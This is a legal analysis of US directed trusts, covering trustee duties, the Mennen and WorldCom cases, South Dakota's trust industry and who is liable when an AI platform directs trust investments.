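The duty may still be worthwhile despite those figures, because Nora will probably bear the $18 million loss if Calder does not, and a warning might prevent part of it. How much it prevents depends on what the recipient can do. The *Rollins* beneficiaries could have ordered a sale as soon as they heard that Tultex was failing, whereas Nora could only try to persuade Martin or ask a court to intervene. A trustee worried about lawsuits might also warn her about every large holding, and she would soon stop reading the warnings.

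The objection about cost applies mainly to monitoring. Apgar combined a duty to stay informed with a duty to pass on what the trustee knew, and staying informed is much more expensive. A duty limited to actual knowledge would spare Calder from reviewing every decision. But, like the trial judge's rule in *McLean*, it would give Calder a reason not to look, and lawyers would argue about what its employees had known.

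That narrower duty is still worth having for conflicts of interest, because they are often easier to recognize than bad investments. Section 11 is only a default rule, so the settlor of Nora's trust could require Calder to write to her within thirty days of learning that Martin has a personal stake in a decision. The terms could also say that Calder need not investigate. Such a clause would have required Calder to tell Nora about Martin's email.

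### An order based on a wrong valuation

Suppose Tom directs Calder in writing to sell the trust's boatyard shares to a rival for $3 million, the figure in a valuer's report. The valuer should have subtracted the trust's $1 million share of a bank loan from its $5 million share of the yard's assets, but subtracted it twice, so the shares are worth $4 million. An employee at Calder, who keeps the loan papers for the trust's accounts, notices the mistake before the sale.

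| Rule | Calder must | Calder may | Calder need not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rollins* | Tell Daniel and Clara's guardian about the mistake | Tell Tom as well | Decide for Tom whether to sell |
| *Duemler* | Follow Tom's order | Tell Tom or the family | Tell anyone, or check what Tom knows |
| Uniform act | Tell Tom, even if he has not asked, and follow a valid order | Warn the family, or ask a court for instructions if it reasonably doubts its duty | Check Tom's valuations, offer an opinion on the price, or warn the family |

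*Rollins* leaves open whether Calder must also tell Tom, because the beneficiaries and the decision-makers in that case were the same people. Telling him would be the obvious way to stop the mistake, and the Virginia statute of the time did not excuse a trustee that made no attempt to prevent a breach of trust. The family could sue Calder for the missing $1 million if it told nobody and the sale went ahead.

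Under *Duemler*, Calder would not be liable for staying silent unless its silence was wilful misconduct. The silence might be wilful misconduct if the rival was also Calder's client and Calder hid the mistake to get that client a bargain.

Under the uniform act, Calder would satisfy section 10 by sending Tom one email. If Calder sent nothing, it would probably be liable for the $1 million, provided the family could show that Tom would have corrected the price. If Tom read the email and still wanted to sell for $3 million, perhaps because the yard urgently needed a new owner, Calder would have to sell unless doing so would be willful misconduct. Calder would not have to tell Daniel that it disagreed, but it would have to answer any reasonable question he asked about the sale.

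The double subtraction is a fact that Calder can check against the loan papers. If the valuer had assumed that boat sales would fall by 5% a year, and Calder expected them to rise, section 11 would let Calder keep its forecast to itself. Some cases involve both fact and opinion. If the valuer had used last year's order book and Calder had received this year's, Calder should send Tom the new one but would not have to say what it thought the orders meant for the price.

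## Keeping one large holding: the Mennen trust and WorldCom's retirement plan

Under Helen's terms, Tom can keep the trust invested in the boatyard for decades, even if Calder would have sold most of the shares in its first year. A trustee normally has a duty to diversify, or spread the trust's money widely enough that one failure can't ruin the beneficiaries. Most American states excuse a trustee who reasonably decides that special circumstances, such as a family business, make keeping one large holding better for the trust's purposes, but a judge may disagree years later, after the business has failed.

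Families that own a business usually want more certainty than that. Wilmington Trust's *The Flexibility and Freedom of a Delaware Directed Trust* (2025), a sales document, describes families with most of their wealth in one business who are uncomfortable leaving investment decisions to a trustee.

Helen could permit Calder to keep the shares, but a trustee can still breach its duty by using a power carelessly. A waiver of the duty to diversify would protect Calder better, especially if an exculpation clause also excused it from liability for the loss. An order never to sell would be the strictest option, but it would bind Calder even if the yard were failing, and some states let a court override terms that harm the beneficiaries.

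A directed trust is more flexible, because Tom, or a committee of relatives and outside experts, can reconsider the holding every year. It also largely relieves the trustee of responsibility for the holding, as it did on the diversification claim in *Rollins*. But under the uniform act, Tom would have a trustee's duty to diversify, so Helen would need to waive it for him too.

### What concentration costs

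Concentration can cost beneficiaries money even if the single holding earns the same average return as a diversified portfolio, because a large loss leaves a smaller base for the next gain. Suppose the boatyard shares are worth $4 million, rise 48% one year and fall 32% the next. Their average return is 8%, but they end at $4.03 million. A $4 million portfolio that rises 24% and then falls 8% has the same average return but ends at $4.56 million.

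A standard approximation captures this effect:

Long-run growth ≈ average return − ½ × volatility²

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, which measures how widely they vary. Variance is volatility squared. At 40% volatility, half the variance is ½ × 0.40² = 0.08, or 8%, which cancels the whole average return.

| | Single stock | Diversified portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 8% | 8% |
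| Volatility | 40% | 16% |
| Half the variance | 8% | 1.3% |
| Long-run growth | About 0% a year | About 6.7% a year |
| Typical value of $4 million after 20 years | About $4 million | About $15 million |
| Chance of ending below $4 million | About 50% | About 3% |

The typical value is the median, and the chances assume, as finance textbooks do, that compound returns follow a bell curve. The *average* is about $19 million in both columns, but the single stock's average depends on a few very large gains, and about four in five such holdings would end below it.

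The formula leaves out the benefits of control that a family values, such as Tom's salary, the jobs at the yard and the extra price that a buyer might pay for a majority of the votes. The example also assumes equal average returns, although Tom may have good reason to expect more from the yard than from the stock market. Nobody can reliably measure the volatility of a private company, because its shares seldom trade, and a family may mistake the lack of a daily price for safety.

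The formula also ignores tax. If selling the shares cost 24% of their value in tax, the trust would have $3.04 million to reinvest. At 6.7% a year, that sum would grow back to $4 million in a little over four years. Tax can therefore justify selling gradually, but it is a weak reason to keep everything for twenty years.

A lawsuit may not recover the growth that the beneficiaries missed. When a trustee negligently keeps an asset, New York courts apply the "lost capital" formula from *Matter of Janes*. They take the asset's value on the date the trustee should have sold it and subtract its later value or sale price. They may then add interest, less any dividends the trust received. If the boatyard shares were still worth $4 million after twenty years, the lost capital would be zero. A diversified portfolio would typically have outgrown them by $11 million, and only interest could make up for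 that.

### How the Mennen trust lost its money

On November 25, 1970, George S. Mennen created a trust for each of his four children and funded them with shares in the family company, which made Speed Stick deodorant. *Master's Report* (LeGrow, 2015) describes the four trusts as having identical terms and nearly identical assets. Wilmington Trust was the corporate trustee of all four, alongside an individual trustee. In 1975 George's son Jeff became the individual trustee of the trust for his brother John. Wilmington Trust could use certain investment powers in that trust only as Jeff directed. Jeff was formally a co-trustee, but he had much the same role as Tom.

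The original holding did well. Colgate-Palmolive bought the company in 1992 for $670 million, according to FA Magazine's *Wilmington Trust Sued By Mennen Heirs For $100M*. John's family alleged that Jeff then invested the trust's cash in young companies that his friends had founded or managed, and on whose boards he sat. They said the trust shrank from more than $100 million to $25 million over about twenty years.

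Wilmington Trust eventually asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to remove Jeff and to give it access to information he was allegedly withholding. *Mennen Development* (2017), by Morris Nichols, the law firm that represented Wilmington Trust in the case, explains that the company feared a lawsuit from the beneficiaries. John and his four children sued both trustees in March 2013. Wilmington Trust resigned that May and settled for an undisclosed sum just before the trial in February 2014. The court therefore never decided whether a corporate trustee was liable for following Jeff's directions for so long.

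### Why the waiver did not protect Jeff

Abigail LeGrow, a judicial officer called a master, heard the case and reported to the court's judges. According to Morris Nichols, she respected the terms that waived the duty to diversify and the rest of the prudent investor rule. The trust's terms also protected Jeff from liability for losses he caused in good faith. Delaware law allowed that protection to cover even gross negligence, but not wilful misconduct.

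Jeff lost because LeGrow found he had acted in bad faith. Delaware defines good faith as honesty together with "the observance of reasonable standards of fair dealing", so a sincere belief is not enough if the conduct is far outside reasonable judgment. Some of the investments served Jeff's own financial interests. He also wanted his family to see him as a skilled financier, and he hid the investments' true value so he could keep using the trust's money. He said he had researched the companies extensively, but he had no records, and LeGrow presumed he had done no research.

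The court upheld the waiver but held the trustee liable for disloyalty. An honest trustee with the same terms could have lost just as much and owed nothing, unless the decisions were so irrational that only bad faith could explain them.

LeGrow's draft report set the award at about $72.4 million plus interest. Morris Nichols' *Mennen v. Wilmington Trust Company* says her final report, in April 2015, raised it to nearly $97 million plus interest at 7.75%. The court then added interest and subtracted the set-offs, and its December 2015 judgment came to $86.6 million. The judgment grew by $18,387.50 a day, adding about $10 million by the time the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it by order on June 21, 2017, in *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust International of Delaware*.

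Jeff argued that a three-year limit had run out for John's children as well as for John, who had received monthly or quarterly statements disclosing all but one of the disputed investments. LeGrow held that John could not represent his children's interests, so his failure to sue did not bind them. John had judged Jeff by whether the monthly payments arrived, had apparently paid no attention to the trust's long-term value, and depended on Jeff emotionally and financially. One daughter had turned eighteen only in September 2010, less than three years before the family sued. If all the children had been a few years older, Jeff might have escaped most of the claims.

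### A judgment that could not reach Jeff's trust

Most of Jeff's wealth was in the trust his father had created for him. It contained a spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary from giving away an interest in the trust and creditors from seizing it. John's family argued that the victims of a disloyal trustee should not count as ordinary creditors, particularly when the trustee was a relative. LeGrow sympathized but ruled against them. A judgment for breach of trust is a debt like any other, and Delaware's legislature had amended its spendthrift statute several times without adding an exception for victims of wrongdoing.

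The family also relied on "impoundment", a doctrine that lets beneficiaries collect from a trustee's own share of a trust he has harmed. LeGrow doubted that Delaware recognized it. Even if it did, Jeff's interest was in a separate trust, and collecting from it would have hurt that trust's other beneficiaries. The Delaware Court of Chancery adopted her reasoning in full in *Mennen v. Wilmington Trust Company* (2017), and the Delaware Supreme Court (2017) affirmed the decision that May. John's family could still pursue whatever Jeff owned outside his trust, but not the trust itself, which held most of his fortune.

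Jeff's trust had the same terms and the same corporate trustee as John's, but a different individual trustee, Owen Roberts, who had held the post since 1975. Jeff tried to influence Roberts's investment decisions and failed. Two trusts are not much evidence, but the comparison suggests that the choice of individual trustee mattered more than the written terms.

### The federal minimum for workplace plans

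An employer setting up a retirement plan has less freedom to limit a trustee's duties and liability than George Mennen had. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets minimum duties for those who run most private workplace retirement plans, and it voids plan terms that would excuse them from liability for breaching those duties. Section 403(a)(1) allows a plan to have a directed trustee, but only "proper" directions bind that trustee. A direction is proper if it follows the plan's terms and does not violate the act.

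*Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2004-03* (Doyle, 2004) explained to the Labor Department's enforcement staff that a directed trustee must refuse an order that it knows *or should know* is improper. The trustee therefore has to ask for the relevant plan documents and read them. This rule is stricter than Delaware's wilful misconduct standard.

However, the trustee does not have to judge whether every investment is wise. With publicly traded shares, its duty to ask questions arises mainly when it has important information that the public lacks. If it knows, for instance, that a company's accounts greatly overstate its earnings, then before obeying an order to buy the stock at the inflated price, it must ask whether the person giving the order knows about the problem and has considered it.

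Public information rarely creates such a duty, and even a steep fall in the share price is not enough by itself. Doyle's exceptions include a bankruptcy that will probably leave shareholders with nothing. The trustee may also need to investigate or refuse orders from a company employee if regulators have formally charged the company or its officers with financial irregularities. It can avoid investigating if an independent fiduciary manages the plan's company stock.

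A federal court in New York applied a similar test in a case about the retirement plan of WorldCom, a telephone company whose employees held its shares in their plan accounts. The shares traded above $60 in 1999 and below $1 in June 2002, when WorldCom announced it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses. It filed for bankruptcy the next month. Employees sued Merrill Lynch, the plan's directed trustee, for not questioning the investment.

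In February 2005 Judge Denise Cote ruled for Merrill Lynch without a trial. She held that a directed trustee without inside information has to question an investment in employer stock only when reliable public information casts serious doubt on the company's short-term survival. The employees had not shown that Merrill Lynch had such information.

Cote's test protects employees very late, since a share that falls from $60 to $1 has already lost 98% of its value. Doyle's main justification for a narrow duty is that market prices already reflect public information, so a plan that buys at the market price is probably not overpaying. That is a good reply to employees who say the trustee should have foreseen the fall, but it does not answer an objection to concentration, because even a fairly priced single stock is much riskier than a diversified portfolio. The risk is worse for employees, who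 may lose their jobs and savings together.

A concentrated holding was hard to challenge under ERISA because, as Doyle notes, the act exempts employer stock in individual accounts from the duty to diversify. Since 2006, federal law has given most employees a more direct remedy by letting them move their own contributions out of a listed employer's shares. John's children had no similar power to move trust money out of Jeff's investments.

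ERISA's rules on self-dealing would have suited the Mennen case better. A directed trustee must have a process for avoiding transactions that the act prohibits, including many in which a fiduciary has a personal interest. If the trustee knows of another fiduciary's breach, it must take reasonable steps to remedy it, such as telling the plan's other fiduciaries or the Labor Department. But Doyle also lets the trustee rely on the director's written assurance that proper procedures are in place, unless the trustee knows the assurance is false, and Jeff might well have signed such an assurance. Doyle is more useful for private trusts in saying that a trustee does not become responsible for a decision merely by questioning it, which removes one reason to stay silent.

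### When a waiver makes sense

The Mennen family's experience before 1992 supports letting settlors waive the duty to diversify. A trustee that had diversified in 1970 would have sold most of the Mennen shares long before Colgate-Palmolive bought the company. That is one success, seen in hindsight, and other family companies failed. But a founder who cannot keep the voting shares together in a trust may give them directly to the children instead, with nobody overseeing the holding. The settlor's choice also deserves weight, because Helen could have left the yard to Daniel outright, and he could have kept every share.

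The argument from Helen's choice weakens over time, because Clara and the later grandchildren never agreed to the risk. A waiver is easiest to defend when the beneficiaries have other wealth and the business still needs the family's votes. It is much harder to defend if Clara needs lifelong care and the boatyard shares will pay for most of it.

Jeff's losses are weak evidence against waivers for family businesses, because the family had already sold its business. The waiver and his power to direct investments stayed in force after the sale, although both were presumably meant to protect that holding. The simplest safeguard is to limit both to the shares of a named company. Tom could then refuse to sell the boatyard, but if he sold it, Calder would have to invest the $4 million under the ordinary duty to diversify.

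If a settlor wants the director to keep investing after a sale, the terms should require independent consent for any investment in which the director, or a friend or relative, has a stake. This is the most direct safeguard against self-dealing like Jeff's. A limit on the total invested in private companies would help even if the director were honest. Under a 10% limit on new private investments, measured by their cost, Jeff could have risked at most about $10 million of a $100 million trust on start-ups.

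More statements would probably not have been enough, since John received them for decades. The terms could instead have required a yearly independent valuation, sent to someone who represents the younger beneficiaries. They could also have required the director to record the reasons for each investment before making it, so that Jeff would have had to produce his research while the money was still in the trust.

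None of this guarantees that a beneficiary can collect a judgment. Delaware's spendthrift statute honors rights that a trust's terms expressly give to creditors. George could therefore have written into all four trusts that a child who harmed a sibling's trust in bad faith must repay it from the child's own trust. But that would also have taken money from Jeff's descendants, who were beneficiaries of his trust. To avoid this, a settlor could instead require a bond that covers dishonesty, because ordinary liability insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing.

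## Competition among US states for trust business: South Dakota

Delaware law limited what John Mennen's family could collect from his brother, and Nora's chance of recovering her $18 million would depend on which state's law governed her trust. The settlor usually chooses that law and can pick a state where nobody in the family lives.

### How a family uses another state's law

Suppose Helen's home state taxes trust income and limits how long a trust can last. According to Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), lawyers would usually advise her to choose South Dakota law in the trust's terms, appoint a trustee located there and give that trustee custody of the assets. The local trustee gives the trust a real connection with South Dakota, so courts elsewhere are more likely to respect her choice of law, though in 2005 no appellate decision had settled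 the point. Several states, including South Dakota, also have statutes under which a local trustee is enough to bring the trust under their courts and law.

This works because most family wealth now consists of shares, bonds and cash. A company in Sioux Falls can own the shares in Helen's boatyard even though the slipways cannot move.

In an ordinary trust, Helen would have to give up control to get this, because a distant company would also decide whether to sell the yard. A directed trust lets her avoid most of that loss. The Sioux Falls company holds title, keeps the records and files the tax returns. Tom still directs the boatyard shares, Ines keeps her veto, and the family's own money manager can run the rest of the portfolio. South Dakota gains office jobs, since South Dakota Codified Laws' *Public trust companies to maintain office and perform trust administration* (2026) requires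 a public trust company to keep an office and carry out trust administration in the state.

South Dakota also has no income tax. *Trust the Process*, Kraning's history of the state's trust industry, compares South Dakota with neighboring Minnesota, which taxes trust income at 5.35% to 9.85%. Kraning reads a 2018 Minnesota court decision as exempting trusts that a trustee runs from outside the state, even if the settlor and beneficiary live in Minnesota. On that reading, a trust that retains $100,000 of investment income a year would save $5,350 to $9,850. States differ in which trusts they tax, so other families might save less. A state can still tax income that arises there, such as rent from a local building.

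### How South Dakota built the business

South Dakota's first financial success was in credit cards. Around 1980 Citibank was paying more to borrow money than state limits on interest let it charge cardholders. South Dakota abolished its limit and invited the bank in, and in 1981 Citibank moved its card business there, bringing about 3,000 jobs.

The state's best-known trust law is a thirteen-word sentence that repealed the rule against perpetuities in 1983. For centuries the rule had stopped settlors from tying up property indefinitely. A future interest was valid only if it was certain to vest or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the settlor created it. Kraning thinks South Dakota repealed the rule to let the Homestake gold mine operate for more than a hundred years, and attracting trusts apparently played no part, though little of the legislative history survives.

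Perpetual trusts became valuable three years later, when Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted the first $1 million from each giver. If a settlor put the exempt sum in a trust, it would escape further estate and gift taxes for as long as state law let the trust last. Nenno calculated in 2005 that $1 million growing at 5% a year after income tax would reach about $131.5 million in a century. If the money were instead subject to a transfer tax every 25 years, the family would have about $10.4 million. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubted his assumptions, and the trust would reach the larger figure only if four generations spent nothing from it.

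Citibank then promoted the state. It hired Pierce McDowell, who had published an article in 1993 on the advantages of South Dakota trusts. He and a colleague gave an average of 125 speeches a year on the subject between 1995 and 2001. In 1997 the governor set up a task force of industry representatives and officials, which still proposes changes to the law.

| Year | Change in South Dakota law | What it allows |
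|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Repeal of the rule against perpetuities | A trust that never has to end |
| 1997 | Statutes on directed trusts and protectors | Advisers who direct the trustee, and protectors who oversee it |
| 1998 | Easier modification | Changes to the terms of an existing trust |
| 2005 | Asset protection trusts | Settlors who benefit from a trust while shielding it from their own creditors |
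| 2007 | Decanting | A trustee's transfer of the property into a new trust |
| 2025 | Trust tax advisers | An adviser who directs the trustee on tax |
| 2026 | Tax reimbursement | Repayment of some settlors' income tax on the trust's earnings |

Afdahl (2026) told the state's trust companies in *New Trust Legislation* that the 2026 law began as a bill for the task force. The reimbursement rule covers only trusts created or administered in South Dakota on or after July 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *South Dakota Revises Trust Provisions, Authorizes Grantor Income Tax Reimbursement* (2026). A family elsewhere must therefore bring its trust to the state to benefit.

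Secrecy attracted foreign money to South Dakota. The United States requires foreign banks to report the accounts of US taxpayers, but it has not joined a separate system for exchanging such information, which 121 countries had joined by 2022. A foreign family can therefore use a South Dakota trustee to avoid reports that a trustee in a participating country would have to make. The Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of financial records, included records of 81 trusts in South Dakota, more than twice as many as in any other state.

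### How much money the state's trust companies hold

South Dakota's trust companies held $607 billion in 2021, the latest year with an official dollar total, or about $685,000 per resident. Kraning reports that they held $104 billion in 2011, so the total grew by about 19% a year. It was only $350 billion in an August 2020 report from the state regulator, according to SiouxFalls.Business' *Growth of South Dakota’s trust industry continues to accelerate*. Some of the growth must have come from rising markets, which increased the value of trusts already there.

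The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) reports 114 trust companies, down from a peak of 118. Of the 114, 69 are public and 45 are private. The overview charts their assets but doesn't give a total.

Kraning considers $607 billion an underestimate because it omits the trust departments of banks. The trust departments of state-chartered banks alone held another $16 billion. The figure also includes every kind of trust, so it does not measure how much money is in directed trusts. The money does not have to be invested in South Dakota.

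### What the 2005 study found

Before Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, the evidence that states were competing for trusts was mostly anecdotal, such as complaints from New York bankers about lost business. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and other institutions filed with four federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. These reports give the number of personal trust accounts in each state and the assets in them. By their count, seventeen states ended the rule against perpetuities in that period.

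They compared the change in those states with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose trust assets rise from $10 billion to $22 billion in a state that repeals the rule, and from $10 billion to $16 billion in a state that keeps it. This method credits the repeal with the extra $6 billion. In its simplest form, their model was:

Trust assets = state effect + year effect + η × repeal + error

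"Repeal" is 1 from the year after a state ends the rule and 0 before then, so η is the estimated gain from repeal. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Delaware's long lead in the business, and the year effect removes changes that hit every state, such as a stock market boom.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated that repeal added about $6 billion, or 20%, to a state's trust assets and about $200,000 to the average account. The average state had $19 billion in trust assets in 2003, and the average account was about $1 million. When they allowed each state its own growth trend, the estimated gain in assets fell to about $4 billion but remained statistically significant.

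Multiplying $6 billion by seventeen states gives roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the federal reports. The direction of the effect is much more certain than this total, which has a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion. The data also don't show which trusts were new and which were old ones that moved.

States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts gained no measurable trust business from repealing the perpetuities rule, while states without such a tax gained an estimated $14 billion each. The gain falls to about $7.5 billion if it includes a puzzling negative estimate for having no tax, which the two scholars attribute to the model's simplicity. In Illinois, which did not tax out-of-state trusts, the average account grew from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years of repeal in 1998. Neighboring Wisconsin also had no perpetuities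 rule, but it taxed out-of-state trusts for most of the period and did not keep up.

The new Illinois accounts were larger than the amount exempt from federal transfer tax. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suggest that families moved their other trust money too, because trustees charge large accounts a lower percentage. Under its 2004 fee schedule, one Chicago company charged 0.95% a year on a $3 million trust and 0.675% on a $10 million trust. The tax exemption may therefore have attracted much more trust money than it covered.

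A state that attracts trusts by not taxing them collects no tax from them directly. The two scholars conclude that legislators compete because local banks and lawyers want the fees and lobby for the laws. According to the official summary of Delaware's 1995 repeal bill, South Dakota and two other states had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware".

### Why the study does not test directed-trust laws

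Sitkoff and Schanzenbach controlled for income tax, asset protection trusts, population and personal income, but not for directed-trust statutes. They were confident that only perpetuities law, creditor protection and state income tax could move billions of dollars, but they based that judgment on interviews with lawyers and trust officers rather than on their data.

States also tended to change several laws at about the same time. Delaware adopted its wilful misconduct standard for directed trusts in 1994 and repealed the perpetuities rule a year later, so the estimated effect of repeal could include money attracted by the new standard. In South Dakota, the directed-trust statute, the task force and Citibank's speeches all date from the mid to late 1990s. The study also left out institutions that do not report to federal bank regulators, which may include many independent trust companies.

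A companion study, *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006), examined the years before the federal generation-skipping transfer tax. It found that states that ended the perpetuities rule then gained no extra trust business, which strengthens the case that tax drove the later movement. But it too tested perpetuities law. Kraning's more recent figures fit the finding on income tax, because Alaska, Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, the states that advisers usually rank beside South Dakota, also leave most such trusts untaxed. He does not compare these states with similar ones that kept their old laws, so his figures cannot show which of South Dakota's laws attracted the money.

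States adopted directed-trust laws at different times and in different strengths, so the laws' effect on trust business can be tested directly. In 2018 Flubacher and Brown counted 44 states with some form of directed-trust statute, 28 of which they considered strong. If these laws attract money by themselves, a state's trust assets should grow faster after it replaces a weak statute with a strong one without changing its perpetuities or tax rules.

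### Whether competition weakens trustees' duties

Erskine (2026) argues in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* that states have systematically weakened fiduciary duties to win business. He objects to broad exculpation clauses, to directed trusts in which nobody may be clearly responsible, and to "silent" trusts, whose beneficiaries may never learn that the trust exists. Silent trusts may do the most harm, because a beneficiary cannot enforce even a strict duty under a trust she has never heard of.

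Erskine also claims that Tennessee has removed good faith from its list of mandatory duties, which a trust's terms cannot override. In a version of his article from two months earlier, he wrote instead that Tennessee and other states let settlors override the duty. The two statements are consistent if Tennessee made good faith a default rule, which trustees must follow unless the trust's terms remove it. That would be a much smaller change than abolishing the duty. Erskine does not quote the statute but relies on a law firm's article that cites section 35-15-105 of Tennessee's code, so a family considering Tennessee should have a lawyer check the section's current wording.

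A more general concern is that Helen, rather than the beneficiaries, chooses the state, with advice from lawyers and trust companies. She cares about Clara and is unlikely to choose a law that lets a trustee rob her. But a clause excusing the trustee's carelessness does Helen no harm on the day she signs, and it benefits the trust company immediately. Competition for Helen's business may therefore protect Clara well against the dangers Helen thinks about but poorly against those that only a trust company's lawyer would notice.

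Flubacher and Brown, a Delaware lawyer and the president of a Delaware trust company, think competition has given settlors what they want. A family can hire a specialist for each task and replace one without disturbing the others, and the trustee charges less. If a state's statute makes a trustee second-guess the trust's directors, lawyers often take the trust to another state.

Their argument about specialists is convincing for a family like Helen's, since few trust officers know how to run a boatyard. Their argument about fees is weaker. The beneficiaries lose a legal claim in return for part of the discount, so a lower fee does not prove that they are better off.

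The two also criticize South Dakota's statute for letting advisers direct only investments and distributions, while Delaware's covers almost any decision. South Dakota's 2025 law on tax advisers narrowed that gap but requires at least one tax adviser to be a fiduciary, which shows that a state can give settlors more flexibility and still impose duties on the new role.

### Michigan's version of the uniform act

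States that adopt the Uniform Directed Trust Act alter it to compete for trust business, according to Greenleaf Trust. Michigan's fraud-or-collusion standard makes the state attractive to directed trustees, but its 2019 version of the act requires trust directors to be fiduciaries, and the trust's terms cannot change that.

Michigan also lets a company serve as a trust director only if state law allows the company to exercise trust powers. New Hampshire, South Dakota and Tennessee accept an ordinary corporation or limited liability company. Michigan's restriction may protect beneficiaries from a director with little money or experience, but it also protects licensed trust companies from competition.

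In Michigan, Nora would have a weaker claim against Calder but a more secure one against her uncle Martin, because the trust's terms could not relieve him of his fiduciary duty.

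## Who answers when an AI system makes a directed trust's decisions

Erskine objects to weakened fiduciary duties partly because of how he expects trustees and directors to use AI. In April 2026 he described a trust that owns a family's business and investments and whose beneficiaries don't know it exists. Its terms remove the duty of good faith, excuse the trustee for following orders, and give investment decisions to a director who is not a fiduciary. The director uses an AI platform that moves the money without a person reviewing each decision, and the platform harms the beneficiaries because it is biased, uses bad data or doesn't account for the family's values. Erskine concludes that "no one is responsible" because the director owes no duty, the trustee has an excuse, and the software is not a legal person.

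The scenario is hypothetical, but Erskine cites a 2025 UBS survey of 317 family offices, the private firms that manage rich families' affairs, in which more than 80% expected to invest in AI within two to three years.

### Which states permit each term

Erskine calls the arrangement lawful in several states. Delaware comes closest to allowing all of it, because the Delaware Code (2024) permits a director who is not a fiduciary and most of the trustee's protection from liability. Another section of the code, quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Beyond the Delaware Statutory Trust Act*, lets the trust's terms restrict or eliminate a fiduciary's duties.

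Under South Dakota Codified Laws' *When trust advisor considered as fiduciary* (2014), a trust's terms could make every investment adviser a non-fiduciary. LegalFix's *Trust advisor as fiduciary* (2024) reproduces the section as amended in 2018, which allows this only if at least one fiduciary also exercises the investment adviser's authority. A beneficiary there should therefore have a fiduciary to sue, but ordinary carelessness in choosing or monitoring the other advisers may not be enough, because the section mentions only gross negligence and willful misconduct.

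| Term in the scenario | Delaware | South Dakota | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust kept secret permanently | Yes, according to Erskine | Yes, according to Erskine | Not among the states Erskine names |
| Investment director with no fiduciary duty | Yes | Only alongside a fiduciary | Yes |
| Trustee who follows the director's orders | Liable only for wilful misconduct | Not liable, even if the director breaches a duty | Not liable, on the statute's wording |

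Erskine also names Tennessee and New Hampshire as states that allow permanent secrecy. But Ferges and colleagues list Tennessee, Idaho and Wyoming among the states that seem to treat every trust director as a fiduciary, so the full combination is probably rarer than Erskine suggests.

### What a court could still reach

Delaware does not let a trust's terms excuse a fiduciary's own wilful misconduct, and its courts can still remove a fiduciary. As the statute is worded, these safeguards cover the trustee but not a director who is not a fiduciary. The director could still be liable for fraud, for example if he took secret payments from the software's supplier and lied about them.

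Wilful misconduct is hard to prove when software gives the orders. Suppose Nora's uncle Martin connects an AI platform directly to Calder's trading system. If Calder's staff notice that a fault is draining the trust and hide it to keep their fee, Nora has a case. But if nobody at Calder looks at the orders, nobody there intends harm. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and want the law to judge them by objective standards. Delaware's test for trustees depends on what a person intended, so automation can remove the evidence a beneficiary needs.

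Nora might do better by arguing that Martin never gave an order. If the trust's terms require him to direct each trade in writing, orders from the platform alone may not count, and Calder would lose its statutory protection. Calder would reply that Martin authorized every order when he connected the system. Nora's argument is weaker in South Dakota, where the statute that LegalFix reproduces protects a trustee even if the adviser exceeds his authority.

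The supplier may have more money than Martin, but its contract is probably with him. If that contract limits claims to one year's fees of $60,000, a claim would cover little of a loss of several million dollars. Martin also has little reason to start a lawsuit that would expose his own choices.

A trustee who hires the supplier may have a better claim. In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski argues that American trustees can probably delegate investing to AI under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on trust investments. The act requires an agent to use reasonable care, which could support a claim against the supplier if a court treated the company, rather than its software, as the agent. Palkowski relies on cases about conventional delegation, so the argument is untested for AI.

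No one can bring any of these claims without knowing enough to sue. Although Erskine writes that the beneficiaries have no standing, secrecy alone doesn't abolish a claim. It keeps them from learning about the claim, which can expire in the meantime. Ferges and colleagues quote a Tennessee statute that gives a beneficiary one year to sue after she *or her representative* receives information that adequately discloses a possible breach. If the settlor appoints someone to receive reports for Nora, her time could run out before she hears of the trust. Erskine sensibly advises families with secret trusts to make sure such a representative owes real fiduciary duties.

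### If the director is a fiduciary

In a state such as Michigan, where Martin would have to be a fiduciary, he could not defend himself by saying that the software chose the investments.

Palkowski's account of delegation suggests that a court would expect Martin to choose the system carefully, set limits on what it may do, and review its work, including after updates. Before switching it on, he should check its record, its data and whether the supplier profits from particular investments. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, he will find it harder to show that he chose it carefully.

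Nora could win by proving that Martin never set a limit on single holdings and that a reasonable limit would have prevented the loss. She would not have to prove why the software bought a particular share. If Martin did everything a careful trustee would have done, she might recover nothing, just as she might if a careful human manager had lost the money.

### How divided powers diffuse responsibility

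Even if everyone owes a duty, dividing the work can make it hard to say who failed. In Nora's $40 million trust, Martin controls $30 million of packaging shares. Suppose a second director, Priya, invests the other $10 million through an AI platform that may put up to 20% in one industry. It buys $2 million of shares in other packaging companies. That is reasonable for a $10 million portfolio, but nobody has given the platform any information about Martin's $30 million. If the new shares fall by 60%, the trust loses another $1.2 million. Priya should have asked about the rest of the trust, but Martin and the platform's supplier can each say that the purchase was outside their job. Calder has records of both holdings but no duty to compare them.

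People also check less carefully when they expect someone else to check. Suppose Priya, Calder and the supplier each review the platform's trades independently, and each catches 80% of serious errors. Only 0.8% get past all three. If each relies on the others and catches only 30%, about 34% get through, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. Erskine also points to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong, which could weaken all three reviews at once.

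Some losses result from several decisions that are each defensible. Priya might choose the second-highest of five risk settings, the supplier's forecasts might be wrong by a normal margin, and Calder might take three days to supply cash, forcing a sale at a bad price. Courts applying the prudent investor rule judge a portfolio as a whole, so a sole trustee would have to defend the combined strategy. Because these decisions are divided, Nora would have to find one person whose part was unreasonable on its own.

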